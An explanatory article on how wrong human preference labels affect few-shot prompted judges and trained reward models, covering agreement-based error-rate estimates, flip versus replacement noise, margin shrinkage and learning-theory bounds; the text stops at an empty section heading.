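# Label errors in few-shot prompted judges and trained reward models

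## What are a prompted judge and a trained reward model, and what is a label error?

Companies that build chatbots need to judge which of two answers is better far more often than they can ask a person, so another model does most of the scoring. Developers use its scores to compare systems, filter data and train the chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the chatbot writes an answer, the scoring model rates it, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. People still set the standard for a good answer by marking which of two answers they prefer, and some of those marks are wrong.

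Developers build the scoring model in two main ways. For a prompted judge, they take a language model that is already trained and instruct it in its prompt to compare answers, often with a few labelled examples. For a reward model, they train a model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, on thousands of labelled pairs or more. A wrong label in the prompt can affect a prompted judge's comparisons but leaves its weights unchanged, whereas a wrong label in the training data can change a reward model's weights.

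### The same pair in a prompt and in a training set

HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, holds about 160,000 training pairs. Each is a preference pair: one prompt, two responses and a label that names the better response. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) includes an example from the dataset in which a user asks why Lucifer is called the morning star. Response A explains that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning sky and that people came to link it with the Devil. Response B states that Lucifer is a planet. A participant in Wu's study picked A, which is factually better. If the label were recorded as B instead, the pair would contain a label error. Even the person who made the choice may not correct such an error. When the study's software displayed B as the participant's own choice, the participant wrote a justification for B and did not object.

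A judge can also work from a zero-shot prompt, which contains no labelled examples (k = 0). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which gave prompted judges their usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", uses a zero-shot prompt as its standard. The prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge, consider qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, explain itself briefly, and end with a code for A, B or a tie. Excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes under this kind of prompt, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%.

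To turn this into a few-shot judge, the developer adds the morning-star example to the prompt, with its question, response A, response B, and the verdict "A". More examples may follow, and the new pair to be judged comes last. The model continues the whole prompt as one text, and the examples shift the probabilities of the possible verdicts. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, so a wrong example affects only the judgments made with that prompt, and deleting it removes the effect completely.

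In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) built prompts of this kind with one, two, four or eight examples, taken from HH-RLHF conversations that 32 trained annotators had relabelled. They instructed the model to follow the pattern in the examples and set aside its own criteria. This wording presumably gives a wrong label more influence than a neutral instruction would. Zheng and colleagues tested a few-shot judge with three examples, one for each possible verdict, but GPT-4 had written the verdicts, so that test has little to do with human error.

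The reward model uses the same pair as a training item. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. The developer takes a pretrained language model and attaches a small linear layer, the "head", which turns the model's final internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number. Call that number r. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, converts two such scores into a probability:

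P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Only the difference between the scores counts. This difference is the reward margin. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that people prefer A, a margin of 2 means 88%, and a margin of −2 means 12%. Training looks for weights that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

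loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

"Chosen" here means whichever response the label names. If the label on the morning-star pair is wrong, B is the chosen response in the loss.

Training then proceeds by gradient steps, small changes to the weights that reduce the loss. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write out the gradient for one pair. With d for the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, it is:

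gradient = (σ(d) − 1) × (gradient of d)

Each training step raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with a strength equal to the probability the model had given to the rejected response being better. Suppose the reward model already scores A two points above B, and A is in fact better. A correct label widens this margin with a strength of only 0.12, because the model has little left to learn from the pair. A wrong label narrows it with a strength of 0.88, about seven times as much, and this ratio grows exponentially with the margin. Early in training, when the margin is near zero, a correct label and a wrong one push about equally hard and cancel out.

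So the better the model already ranks a pair, the larger the update a wrong label on it causes. The loss alone can't distinguish a wrong label on a pair the model ranks correctly from a correct label on a pair it ranks wrongly. Because the weights are shared across all inputs, the update also affects other comparisons. It may slightly raise the scores of other short, confident statements that resemble B and slightly lower those of other hedged explanations that resemble A. Updates from correctly labelled pairs counteract this, and the outcome depends on the balance over the whole dataset.

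Xie and colleagues find that the size of the step also depends on how far apart the two responses are in the model's internal representation. The step on the head is proportional to that distance, and for the rest of the network the distance sets an upper bound on the step. They are concerned with correct labels on near-identical responses, such as two programs that differ by one bug, where the model gets too weak a signal. The same arithmetic applies to wrong labels, so an error can move the weights much more when the two responses are very different than when they are nearly identical.

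### Where the skill comes from

The judge's competence comes mostly from its earlier training. Zheng and colleagues note that models like GPT-4 have often been through RLHF and so already track human preferences. The k examples adjust that competence, though the change can be small. In the experiment by He and colleagues, examples with only labels raised average accuracy from the zero-shot judge's 45.2% to 48.9% for harmlessness, and from 49.6% to 50.1% for helpfulness. Random guessing among their three verdicts, A, B and neutral, would score 33%. Their judges had to predict one particular annotator's verdicts, which is harder than matching a majority, so the gain could well differ in other uses.

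A reward model also starts from a pretrained model and inherits a good deal of knowledge about language and facts, but it does not inherit a ranking of answers. Before training, the numbers in its scoring head are arbitrary, so its scores for the two morning-star answers mean nothing. Only training on the labels makes a high score mean "better". Without labels, a reward model therefore cannot judge answers at all, whereas a few-shot judge still works as a zero-shot judge.

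*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that compare websites, uses both kinds of scorer and gives the usual reasons for each: an off-the-shelf judge needs no training data, while a reward model with enough data from the task can be more accurate and cheaper to run. If the judge's earlier training included RLHF, human labels shaped it too. Its zero-shot accuracy already reflects the effect of errors in those labels, and the person writing the prompt can't remove them.

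Generative reward models fall between the two. Developers train their weights on preference pairs, but the model writes out a judgment before it gives its verdict or score. Researchers use these terms loosely. *FairJudge* (2026) trains the weights of what it calls a judge, and Lambert uses "generative reward model" for any language model that acts as a judge, whether or not it was trained to.

### Kinds of label error

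The label error rate, e, is the share of labels that name the wrong response. "Wrong" needs a standard, and for matters of taste the standard is open to dispute. He and colleagues, for instance, treat disagreement between annotators as something to model and not as noise. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, offer a tidy way to think about it, in two stages. First a person forms a preference, with probabilities that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Then something external, such as a distraction, may reverse the label. If p is the probability that the person prefers A and ε the probability of a reversal, the dataset records A with probability

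(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Even when ε is zero, some labels mark the response with the lower true score as better. About 27% do when the scores differ by 1. A dataset does not show which stage produced a surprising label.

Experimenters mostly treat the labels in an existing dataset as correct, reverse some of them, and report the share they reversed. That share doesn't account for errors already in the data. If 20% of the labels were already wrong and the experimenter reverses a random 30%, the true error rate becomes 38% rather than 50%, because some of the reversals correct existing errors.

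The simplest error to insert is the random flip, which reverses each label with the same probability, whatever the pair contains. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) defines noise in preference data as swapping the chosen and rejected responses with probability p. Learning theorists call this process random classification noise. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys results on it and distinguishes it from poisoning, where an adversary deliberately tampers with the data.

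Random replacement is a different procedure that sounds confusingly similar. The experimenter discards a label and draws a new one at random, which Shen and colleagues say is the custom in image classification. With two possible labels, the new label matches the old one half the time, so replacing 50 labels out of 100 makes about 25 of them wrong. In general, replacing a share r of two-way labels gives an error rate of r/2.

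Researchers report label noise either as the share of labels replaced at random or as the share flipped. With two-way labels, the error rate e is half the share replaced at random. So "50% random labels" means e = 25%, or three correct labels for every wrong one, while "50% flipped labels" means e = 50%, which leaves no information. Replacing every label at random also gives e = 50%. Flipping every label gives e = 100%, but the labels are still perfectly informative, with their meaning reversed. If ties count as a third verdict, replacing half the labels at random makes about a third of them wrong.

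Flipping a label in a few-shot prompt also changes the label balance, which is the proportion of each verdict among the examples. He and colleagues kept this balance even wherever k allowed. In a set of four examples with two verdicts for A and two for B, one flip produces a 75% to 25% split. Either the wrong example or the imbalance could then change the judge's verdicts. A standard reward model scores each response separately and never receives the letters A and B, so flips in its training set don't create this imbalance.

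Real annotators do not make mistakes at a constant rate. An error is input-dependent when its probability varies with the pair, and errors are usually expected to be more common when the responses are close in quality. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, state that in any classification task, difficult or ambiguous cases are more likely to get a wrong label than easy ones. Xu and colleagues call the assumption of a fixed flip rate ungrounded in practice. Their model estimates ε for each pair from the length of the responses, how predictable the text is to a language model, and the margin between the two scores. On this view, the morning-star pair should have a low ε because one answer contains a plain factual mistake. Two datasets can share the same average e but have their errors on very different kinds of pairs.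 Wu's reward models performed much worse when the flips fell on close pairs than when the same number fell on clear ones.

### What "degrades gracefully" means

Three quantities can test whether a prompted judge or a trained reward model degrades gracefully under noise, a claim people often make without saying what they would measure. All three are based on pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the judge or reward model picks the better response, measured with unflipped test labels.

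The slope is the number of accuracy points lost per additional point of e. It needs a stated range because the curve may not be straight. In Wu's smaller reward model, flipping the first 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, and the steepest losses came above 30%, so a slope measured from 0 to 10% would make the model look almost immune to label errors. A flat slope also doesn't prove that the scores are undamaged, because a pair counts as correct however small the gap between its scores, and accuracy can stay the same while the reward margin shrinks.

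Another measure is the accuracy that remains at e = 50%, when the labels carry no information. We would expect a reward model to fall to chance, which is 50% on two-way comparisons, and Wu's models did fall to about that level. For a few-shot judge, the baseline is its own zero-shot accuracy. It might keep all of that accuracy if it ignores the examples, or drop below it if it follows them.

The last quantity is the spread between repeated runs, which use different random seeds for a reward model and different draws of examples for a judge. Wu trained each reward model with three or five seeds. He and colleagues drew one set of examples per condition and acknowledge that they may not have measured some of the variance. This is a serious omission when the pool contains wrong labels. Suppose 25% of the labels in a pool are wrong and a developer draws eight examples at random. About one prompt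 in ten will contain no errors, and about one in nine will have errors in at least half of its examples. If a reward model is trained on 160,000 pairs from the same source, the share of wrong labels in its training data will be within a fraction of a percentage point of 25% every time. Two teams could therefore build few-shot judges from the same pool with the same procedure and reach opposite conclusions about how well judges tolerate bad labels.

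## How often are human preference labels wrong?

Most preference pairs have no known correct label, so researchers can't count the wrong labels directly. Instead, they have two people label the same pairs and report how often the two agree.

The most quoted agreement rates are several years old. Shen and colleagues give them as 76% for summarising and 73% for following instructions. The summarising figure goes back to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which paid labellers compared summaries of Reddit posts. Agreement in that study varied by group and dataset. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of one subset, the researchers agreed with each other on 73% of it, and labellers agreed with each other on 72% of the training data. The other figure comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT.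 Its training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired without the screening test the first group had passed, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening evidently did not increase agreement.

Agreement is lower for HH-RLHF. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 pairs themselves and agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63%. They had chosen the crowdworkers by spot-checking the workers' writing and had not filtered them on label quality. They suspect that these pairs were a poor sample, because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

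The 81% agreement between experts that Zheng and colleagues reported excludes ties and covers only the opening questions of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part chatbot tasks. Counting ties as a third verdict lowers it to 63%. On the follow-up questions, agreement is 82% without ties and 67% with them. The 63% on MT-Bench is still a better result than the 63% on HH-RLHF, because chance agreement is lower with three verdicts than with two.

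Newer datasets often report other statistics. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for NVIDIA's dataset of more than 40,000 pairs. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The 0.89 describes the data after cleaning, so it can't be compared directly with the figures above. Three to five annotators rated each pair from −3 to 3, and the team kept the three closest ratings and dropped the pair if those differed by more than two points. The weighting also penalises small gaps very lightly. Two annotators who pick opposite responses as "slightly better" barely lower the score, although one of them would have to be wrong if the labels were two-way. For these reasons, the 0.89 can't be converted into an error rate for a single annotator's labels.

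Two 2026 studies report lower agreement. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, three raters compared 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues and reached a kappa of 0.52. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56% of the time.

### From agreement to an error rate

When two people disagree on a two-way pair, only one of their two labels is wrong, so the disagreement rate is not the label error rate. Some researchers nevertheless treat the disagreement rate as noise. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the noise in human MT-Bench votes at 19–37%, which is 100% minus the agreement rates of 81% and 63%. The 37% figure also counts it as an error when one person votes for a tie and the other picks a winner.

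A better conversion starts from two annotators who each err with probability e, independently of one another. They agree when both are right, with probability (1 − e)², and when both are wrong, with probability e². If a is the agreement rate, then

a = (1 − e)² + e²

and solving for the value of e below one half gives

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

If one side of the comparison is always right, every disagreement is an error by the other side, so e is 1 − a. The table gives both versions, rounded to whole percentage points.

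| Comparison | Agreement (a) | e if both sides err equally | e if one side is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, expert with expert, no ties | 81% | 11% | 19% |
| Reddit summaries, labeller with researcher | 77% | 13% | 23% |
| InstructGPT, labeller with labeller | 73% | 16% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, crowdworker with researcher | 63% | 25% | 37% |

The right-hand column makes sense only where one side can be treated as the standard, as Anthropic's researchers might be. They presumably made some mistakes too. If they mislabeled 10% of pairs, 63% agreement would mean the crowdworkers mislabeled about 34%. With only 320 pairs, the margin of error on the 63% is about five points either way, so the estimate that assumes both groups have the same error rate could be anywhere from 20% to 30%.

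### Shared mistakes

The formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard. In the extreme case where annotators never err on 46% of pairs and guess at random on the other 54%, they would still agree 73% of the time, but their error rate would be 27% rather than 16%. As long as annotators err independently on each pair and do no worse than chance on any, the true rate lies between the two columns of the table. So 73% agreement means an e of 16% to 27%, and 63% means 25% to 37%.

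Even the upper limit can be too low if most people pick the wrong response on some pairs. Anthropic's researchers told crowdworkers to reward honest answers, but found that the workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. When two workers are both fooled by a made-up link, their shared mistake raises the agreement rate. Suppose two annotators are both fooled on 10% of pairs and err independently on 10% of the rest. They would agree on about 84% of all pairs, and the formula would give an error rate of 9%, although the true rate would be 19%.

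### Is disagreement error or information?

Differences of taste bias the estimate in the other direction. If 84% of people prefer A and 16% prefer B, two people picked at random agree 73% of the time. Two careless annotators who each err on 16% of pairs agree equally often, so we can't distinguish taste from error by the agreement rate alone.

Much practical work treats disagreement between annotators as noise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the assumption in standard reward modelling that each label is a noisy sample of one stable preference, so enough labels will average out to it. Wang and colleagues likewise dropped pairs with large disagreements, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something.

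On the opposing view, disagreement is information about the people who will use the model. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long, and notes that some tasks may have no single correct preference. According to Wu, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that over 30% of examples show disagreement with systematic causes. If a developer averages such labels, the reward model fits the majority's preferences and leaves out everyone else's.

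In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 61.65% of pairs when they gave one overall preference, but on 69.00% when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.53% when they judged safety alone. By the formula, e would fall from 26% to 19% for helpfulness and 21% for safety. At least some of the apparent error, then, came from people weighing helpfulness against safety differently.

The summarising study, by contrast, suggests that disagreements often come from errors. Its researchers agreed on 65% to 80% of pairs, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. Discussion should settle disagreements caused by overlooking a mistake in a summary, but few that come from differences of taste. Colleagues can also persuade each other on matters of taste, though, so the 95% doesn't prove that all the earlier disagreements were errors.

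The most direct test is to ask the same person twice, which holds taste fixed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. If the errors on the two occasions were independent, that implies an e of 20%, in the same range as the estimates from different people. This estimate is rough, because with only 75 pairs the agreement rate has a margin of error of about eleven points either way. Participants could also answer "about the same", which would count as a change of mind. And the pairs tested whether a chatbot should use personal facts about the participant, a question on which people may waver. Still, a stable difference in taste can't explain why people changed their own answers about a third of the time.

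*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of robot behaviour, has each participant label the same 20 scenarios twice and gives more weight to those whose answers are more stable. Disagreements between participants stay in the data. Researchers can rarely check labellers' consistency this way in existing text preference datasets, because many have only one label per pair and no reliable record of who gave it.

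Whether a minority label counts as an error depends on what the scorer is for. A standard reward model gives each response one score for all users, so it can't match both sides of an honest disagreement. If the majority's choice is the standard, a minority label affects the model in the same way as a mistake, so it makes sense to include such labels in e. Some judges, such as those of He and colleagues, have to predict one person's verdicts, and for them it would be wrong to count that person's unusual taste as error.

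### Do annotators have a preference to report?

Both views assume that an annotator has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is often untrue, especially for questions about values. They draw on a long line of survey research in which people answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

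The evidence comes from two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request in different words. When annotators rated two equivalent requests, their ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

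They then tested whether inconsistent raters change the majority verdict. For each annotator, they compared the spread of ratings within a theme with the spread in random sets of that person's ratings, then used this measure of consistency to split the annotators at the median. The more consistent half rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. In simulations that drew five annotators at a time, filtering out the inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged a request harmful for 18.6% of requests.

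The 18.6% figure may combine two different filters. An appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when only the consistent half of the annotators voted, and 11 changed when only the inconsistent half did. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 requests, but the two counts together are 18.6% of about 150. The measure of inconsistency is also debatable, since an annotator who sees large differences between mild and severe requests on the same theme will have a wide spread for good reason. There are no known correct answers, so the changed verdicts are not necessarily improvements. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

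The 13-point gap matters more for error rates. Random flips cancel out when enough people vote, but if the less reliable raters are also more lenient, their errors skew in one direction, and adding more raters of the same kind won't remove the bias. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it when hiring.

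### The swapped-choice experiment

Wu tested whether people notice when someone changes their answer. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, a new page showed the selected response by itself and asked for a reason. On four trials per person, 200 in all, the page instead showed the rejected response under a heading that labeled it as the participant's choice. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of these trials, and 39 of the 50 reported none of their four swaps.

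The 91% is the share of swaps that went undetected, not the share of preference labels that are wrong or arbitrary. The participants had already made their choices when the swap took place, and in ordinary labelling the platform would have stored those choices correctly. The experimenter set the rate of swaps, so the study can't be used to estimate how often real labels get reversed. People who missed a swap had not always forgotten their choice. The coding counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the response was not the one they had picked, so complaints about its quality did not count. Some participants wrote reasons that fitted their original choice, and 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation. Swaps were also hard to detect because the page showed neither the other response nor the letters A and B.

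The experiment shows that asking annotators to explain a recorded choice is a poor way to catch errors. If a software fault reversed the labels, most annotators would probably defend the wrong ones. The experiment also suggests that many of the preferences were weak, though a person can prefer one response for good reasons and soon forget which one it was.

In the same study, the participants' own choices matched the HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. If the participants and the original crowdworkers erred equally often, both would have an error rate of about 33%. If the dataset's error rate is 25%, the participants' would be about 38%. The participants were doing a short online task without training, so their errors are probably a poor guide to those of professional labellers. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that HH-RLHF's error rate is anywhere near 10%.

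### A realistic range, and where the errors fall

Four values of e cover most of this evidence:

- 10% is about right for skilled annotators when ties are left out, as on MT-Bench.
- 16% corresponds to the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers.
- 25% is the estimate for HH-RLHF if researchers and crowdworkers err equally.
- 37% is the estimate for HH-RLHF if the researchers are always right. It is a pessimistic figure but not an absurd one, since the same rate follows if all the disagreement comes from pairs on which people toss a coin.

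These are averages, and the error rate depends on how hard the pair is to judge. The summarising study has the cleanest evidence from human labels, because the same group of researchers judged both easy and hard pairs. They agreed on about 80% of pairs when one summary came from a person and the other from a basic model, and on about 65% when both came from the same trained model. The formula gives error rates of 11% and 23% respectively. On MT-Bench, agreement between GPT-4 and the human experts rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two chatbots widened.

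The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fits this pattern. People repeated 74% of the choices they had called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better", though the samples were only 46 and 29 pairs, so the difference could be due to chance. Labels from language models may show the same pattern. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) had models vote on which of two grammar corrections was better. On pairs where human annotators reached a consensus, the models' label matched it 77% of the time when their vote was unanimous and 58% of the time when it was two to one.

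Clear pairs contain errors too. One PRISM annotator gave 91 out of 100 to a reply that only repeated the user's message, which looks like inattention. Annotators therefore seem to make occasional careless mistakes on all pairs and to come closer to guessing on the hardest ones. An experiment that flips 16% of labels at random puts too many errors on clear pairs and too few on close ones. In Wu's tests, errors on clear pairs harmed reward models much less than errors on close pairs, so such experiments may understate the damage from real errors.

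## What does the theory of learning from noisy labels predict?

Theorists have studied random flips since the 1980s. People's actual errors are messier, but the random case gives a baseline.

### What a flip does to a preference

Suppose a share p of careful annotators would pick response A, and each label then reverses with probability e. The expression that Xu and colleagues use for the recorded labels simplifies to:

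noisy p = (1 − 2e)p + e

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build their analysis on the same formula. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what it does to a majority:

noisy p − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

As long as e is below 50%, the factor (1 − 2e) is positive and most labels are still for the option that most people prefer. If 70% of people prefer A and a quarter of the labels flip, 60% of the labels are still for A. With enough labels on that pair, a model would learn that most people prefer A.

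A reward model mainly has to identify the better of two responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, call this order consistency, meaning that the model can rescale the true scores as long as it keeps their order. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that a chatbot improves when trained against a reward that ranks all responses correctly, even if the sizes of the scores are wrong.

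### Why margins shrink

Label errors do distort the size of the reward margins. The Bradley-Terry loss fits each margin to the log-odds of the recorded labels, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of labels favoring one response. For a pair with a true p of 0.95, the correct margin is 2.94. At an error rate of e = 16%, the recorded share falls to 0.806 and the fitted margin to 1.42, about half the correct value, although the ranking is still right.

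| Error rate (e) | 1 − 2e | Labels needed, relative to e = 0 | Fitted margin for p = 0.95 | Largest possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 2.94 | no limit |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.6 | 1.82 | 2.20 |
| 16% | 0.68 | 2.2 | 1.42 | 1.66 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| 37% | 0.26 | 15 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The last column follows from the gradient. Suppose the model represents 100 pairs in much the same way, all with an obvious winner, and 16 of the labels are flipped. At a margin of 1.66, each of the 84 correct labels pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.16, and each of the 16 wrong ones pushes it down with a strength of 0.84. The total pushes cancel, so the margin stops growing.

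A smaller margin makes it easier for other errors to flip a learned ranking. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) explains that the ranking flips when the estimation error on a pair exceeds the margin between its responses, so close pairs are misranked first.

Flips can also change the order of responses that nobody compared directly, because they compress large margins proportionally more than small ones. Suppose A truly scores 6 points above C, while B scores 2.5 above D and D scores 2.5 above C. A is then one point better than B. At e = 16%, the labels comparing A with C imply a margin of 1.65, and the two smaller steps imply 1.32 each, or 2.63 in total. A model that fits these three comparisons perfectly ranks B above A, however many labels it is trained on. This may be rare in practice, since a real reward model is trained on other comparisons too, but the claim that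 the ranking survives is strictly true only for each pair taken separately.

### How many more labels

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gives the classic argument about sample size. A learner has a list of candidate rules and keeps the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. If a share e of the labels is wrong, the true rule disagrees with only that share. A rule that is wrong on a share d of cases disagrees with a share e + d(1 − 2e) of the labels. At e = 25%, a rule that misranks 10% of pairs disagrees with 30% of the labels, five points more than the true rule. With clean labels, the gap would be ten points.

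Random variation in a measured rate shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many. The number of labels needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², shown in the third column of the table. This factor estimates how the requirement grows, not how many labels a particular model needs. It is most accurate for close pairs. For a pair with p = 0.95 at e = 16%, the true factor is about seven, while the formula gives about two, although such a pair needs few labels to begin with.

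Later bounds have the same form. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) derive an error bound that grows as 1/(1 − 2e) and, for standard kinds of model, shrinks as 1/√n. Chowdhury and colleagues obtain an error of order (1/(1 − 2e))·√(d/n) for preference data, with d parameters and n pairs. To keep either bound constant as e rises, n must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)². Both results assume a loss corrected for a known error rate, but the usual Bradley-Terry loss has no such correction.

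Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse uncorrected losses. One of them is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their data form two clouds of points, one for each correct answer, and training stops after a limited number of steps. The error rate on new cases then stays near zero while e is below

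½ − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N)

where N is the number of pairs, γ measures how tightly each cloud clusters, and C is an unspecified constant. For N = 160,000 the square root is about 0.009. If C were 1, the model would tolerate error rates up to 47% with γ = 1 but only 35% with γ = 1/8. We don't know C, so these figures only illustrate how much depends on how well separated the preferences are. Near 50%, the error rate climbs in almost a straight line to one half. The predicted accuracy curve is therefore flat at first and steep at the end. The setting is simpler than real reward modelling, because the model only has to choose between two fixed answers.

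By the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule, HH-RLHF's 160,000 pairs at e = 25% carry about as much information as 40,000 correctly labelled ones. This loss may have only a small effect on the trained chatbot. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive that the improvement a chatbot can get from a reward model grows only as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, if training may move the chatbot far enough from its starting point. Cutting M from 160,000 to 40,000 would lower the improvement by about 6%. They prove the same growth for labels with Bradley-Terry randomness, though the guaranteed gain depends on the amount of noise. In their experiments, this growth took more comparisons to appear when the noise had changed a third of the labels. The 6% is a rough estimate because it combines their law with a rule for random flips, which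 do not fall mostly on close pairs as Bradley-Terry noise does.

### Memorised errors

All of this relies on errors cancelling out, but a reward model seldom gets several labels for the same pair. Sun and colleagues note that a typical response appears in just one comparison. So the errors must cancel across pairs that the model represents similarly. A large network can lower its loss further by fitting each pair separately, but then it also learns the wrong labels.

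*Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang et al., 2017) showed that ordinary image classifiers can fit a training set whose labels are completely random. By contrast, *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick et al., 2017) reported that a classifier of handwritten digits stayed above 90% accuracy when trained with 100 random labels for every correct one.

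The two results are compatible. Zhang and others showed what a network can memorise if training continues long enough. Rolnick and others had plenty of data, and the correct label was still the most common one for each kind of image. Random labels also did less harm in their task than they would in preference learning, because they were spread over ten digits. With only two possible labels, 100 random labels for each correct one would make the error rate e 49.5%, and training would need about 10,000 times as much data.

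Im and Li's guarantee covers only early training, before the loss has fallen far, so the length of training matters as well as e. A developer can watch for memorisation by comparing the reward model's predictions with its training labels. If 16% of the labels are wrong, a model that has learned only the general pattern should match at most about 84% of them. A much higher match rate means it has fitted individual errors.

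### Errors that depend on the pair

The majority argument holds only if the error probability is below 50% on each kind of pair, which a low average does not guarantee. Suppose annotators mislabel 70% of the pairs in a particular tenth of the data, perhaps because those responses contain convincing made-up links, and 10% of the rest. The average e is 16%. If labels were flipped at random at that rate, the ideal reward model would still rank every pair correctly. Here it would get that tenth of the pairs wrong, and more labels of the same kind would only make it misrank them more consistently.

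Angluin and Laird give a two-case example of this. One case makes up 10% of the data and has a 60% error rate, and the other makes up 90% and has a 48% error rate. The average is 49.2%, below one half, but the rule that best fits the labels is wrong about the first case. *CleanRM* (2026) states the corresponding result for reward models trained on single responses marked good or bad, which is that wrong labels dominate the gradient where the error probability is high. Im and Li suggest that their theorem would apply to unequal error rates if one used the average. That seems safe when the rates do not depend on the content of the pairs, but Angluin and Laird's example shows that it does not hold in general.

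Errors that concentrate on close pairs are less harmful as long as the error rate on those pairs stays below 50%. They leave the ideal ranking intact but slow learning on pairs that were already slow to learn. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 37% of labels on such pairs flip, only 52.6% of labels name A. A's lead over B shrinks from 20 points to 5.2, and the reward model needs about 15 times as many of these pairs to detect it.

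One-sided label errors can be harmless or serious, depending on what they favour. Nishimori and colleagues show that if annotators favour whichever response appears first, the errors affect a reward model in the same way as random flips at the average rate, because swapping the two responses only changes the sign of the margin. The result holds only if display order is unrelated to the responses' content.

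However, if annotators are biased towards a feature that a reward model can detect, such as length, the model learns the bias. Suppose annotators wrongly pick the longer response 40% of the time when the shorter one is better, and never make the reverse mistake. Natarajan and colleagues show that unequal error rates like these move the decision threshold. Here, most labels favour the longer response whenever more than 17% of careful annotators would prefer it.

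### Why errors in a prompt don't average out

A few-shot judge has too few examples for label errors to cancel reliably. The table gives the chances if a developer draws examples at random from a pool with error rate e.

| Error rate (e) | At least one of 4 wrong | At least one of 8 wrong | Most of 5 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 1% |
| 16% | 50% | 75% | 3% |
| 25% | 68% | 90% | 10% |
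| 37% | 84% | 98% | 27% |

Testing the judge on more pairs doesn't average these errors out, because every prompt contains the same mislabelled examples. Drawing new examples for each comparison would stabilise the average accuracy, but mislabelled examples could still affect individual verdicts.

### A Bayesian account of the judge

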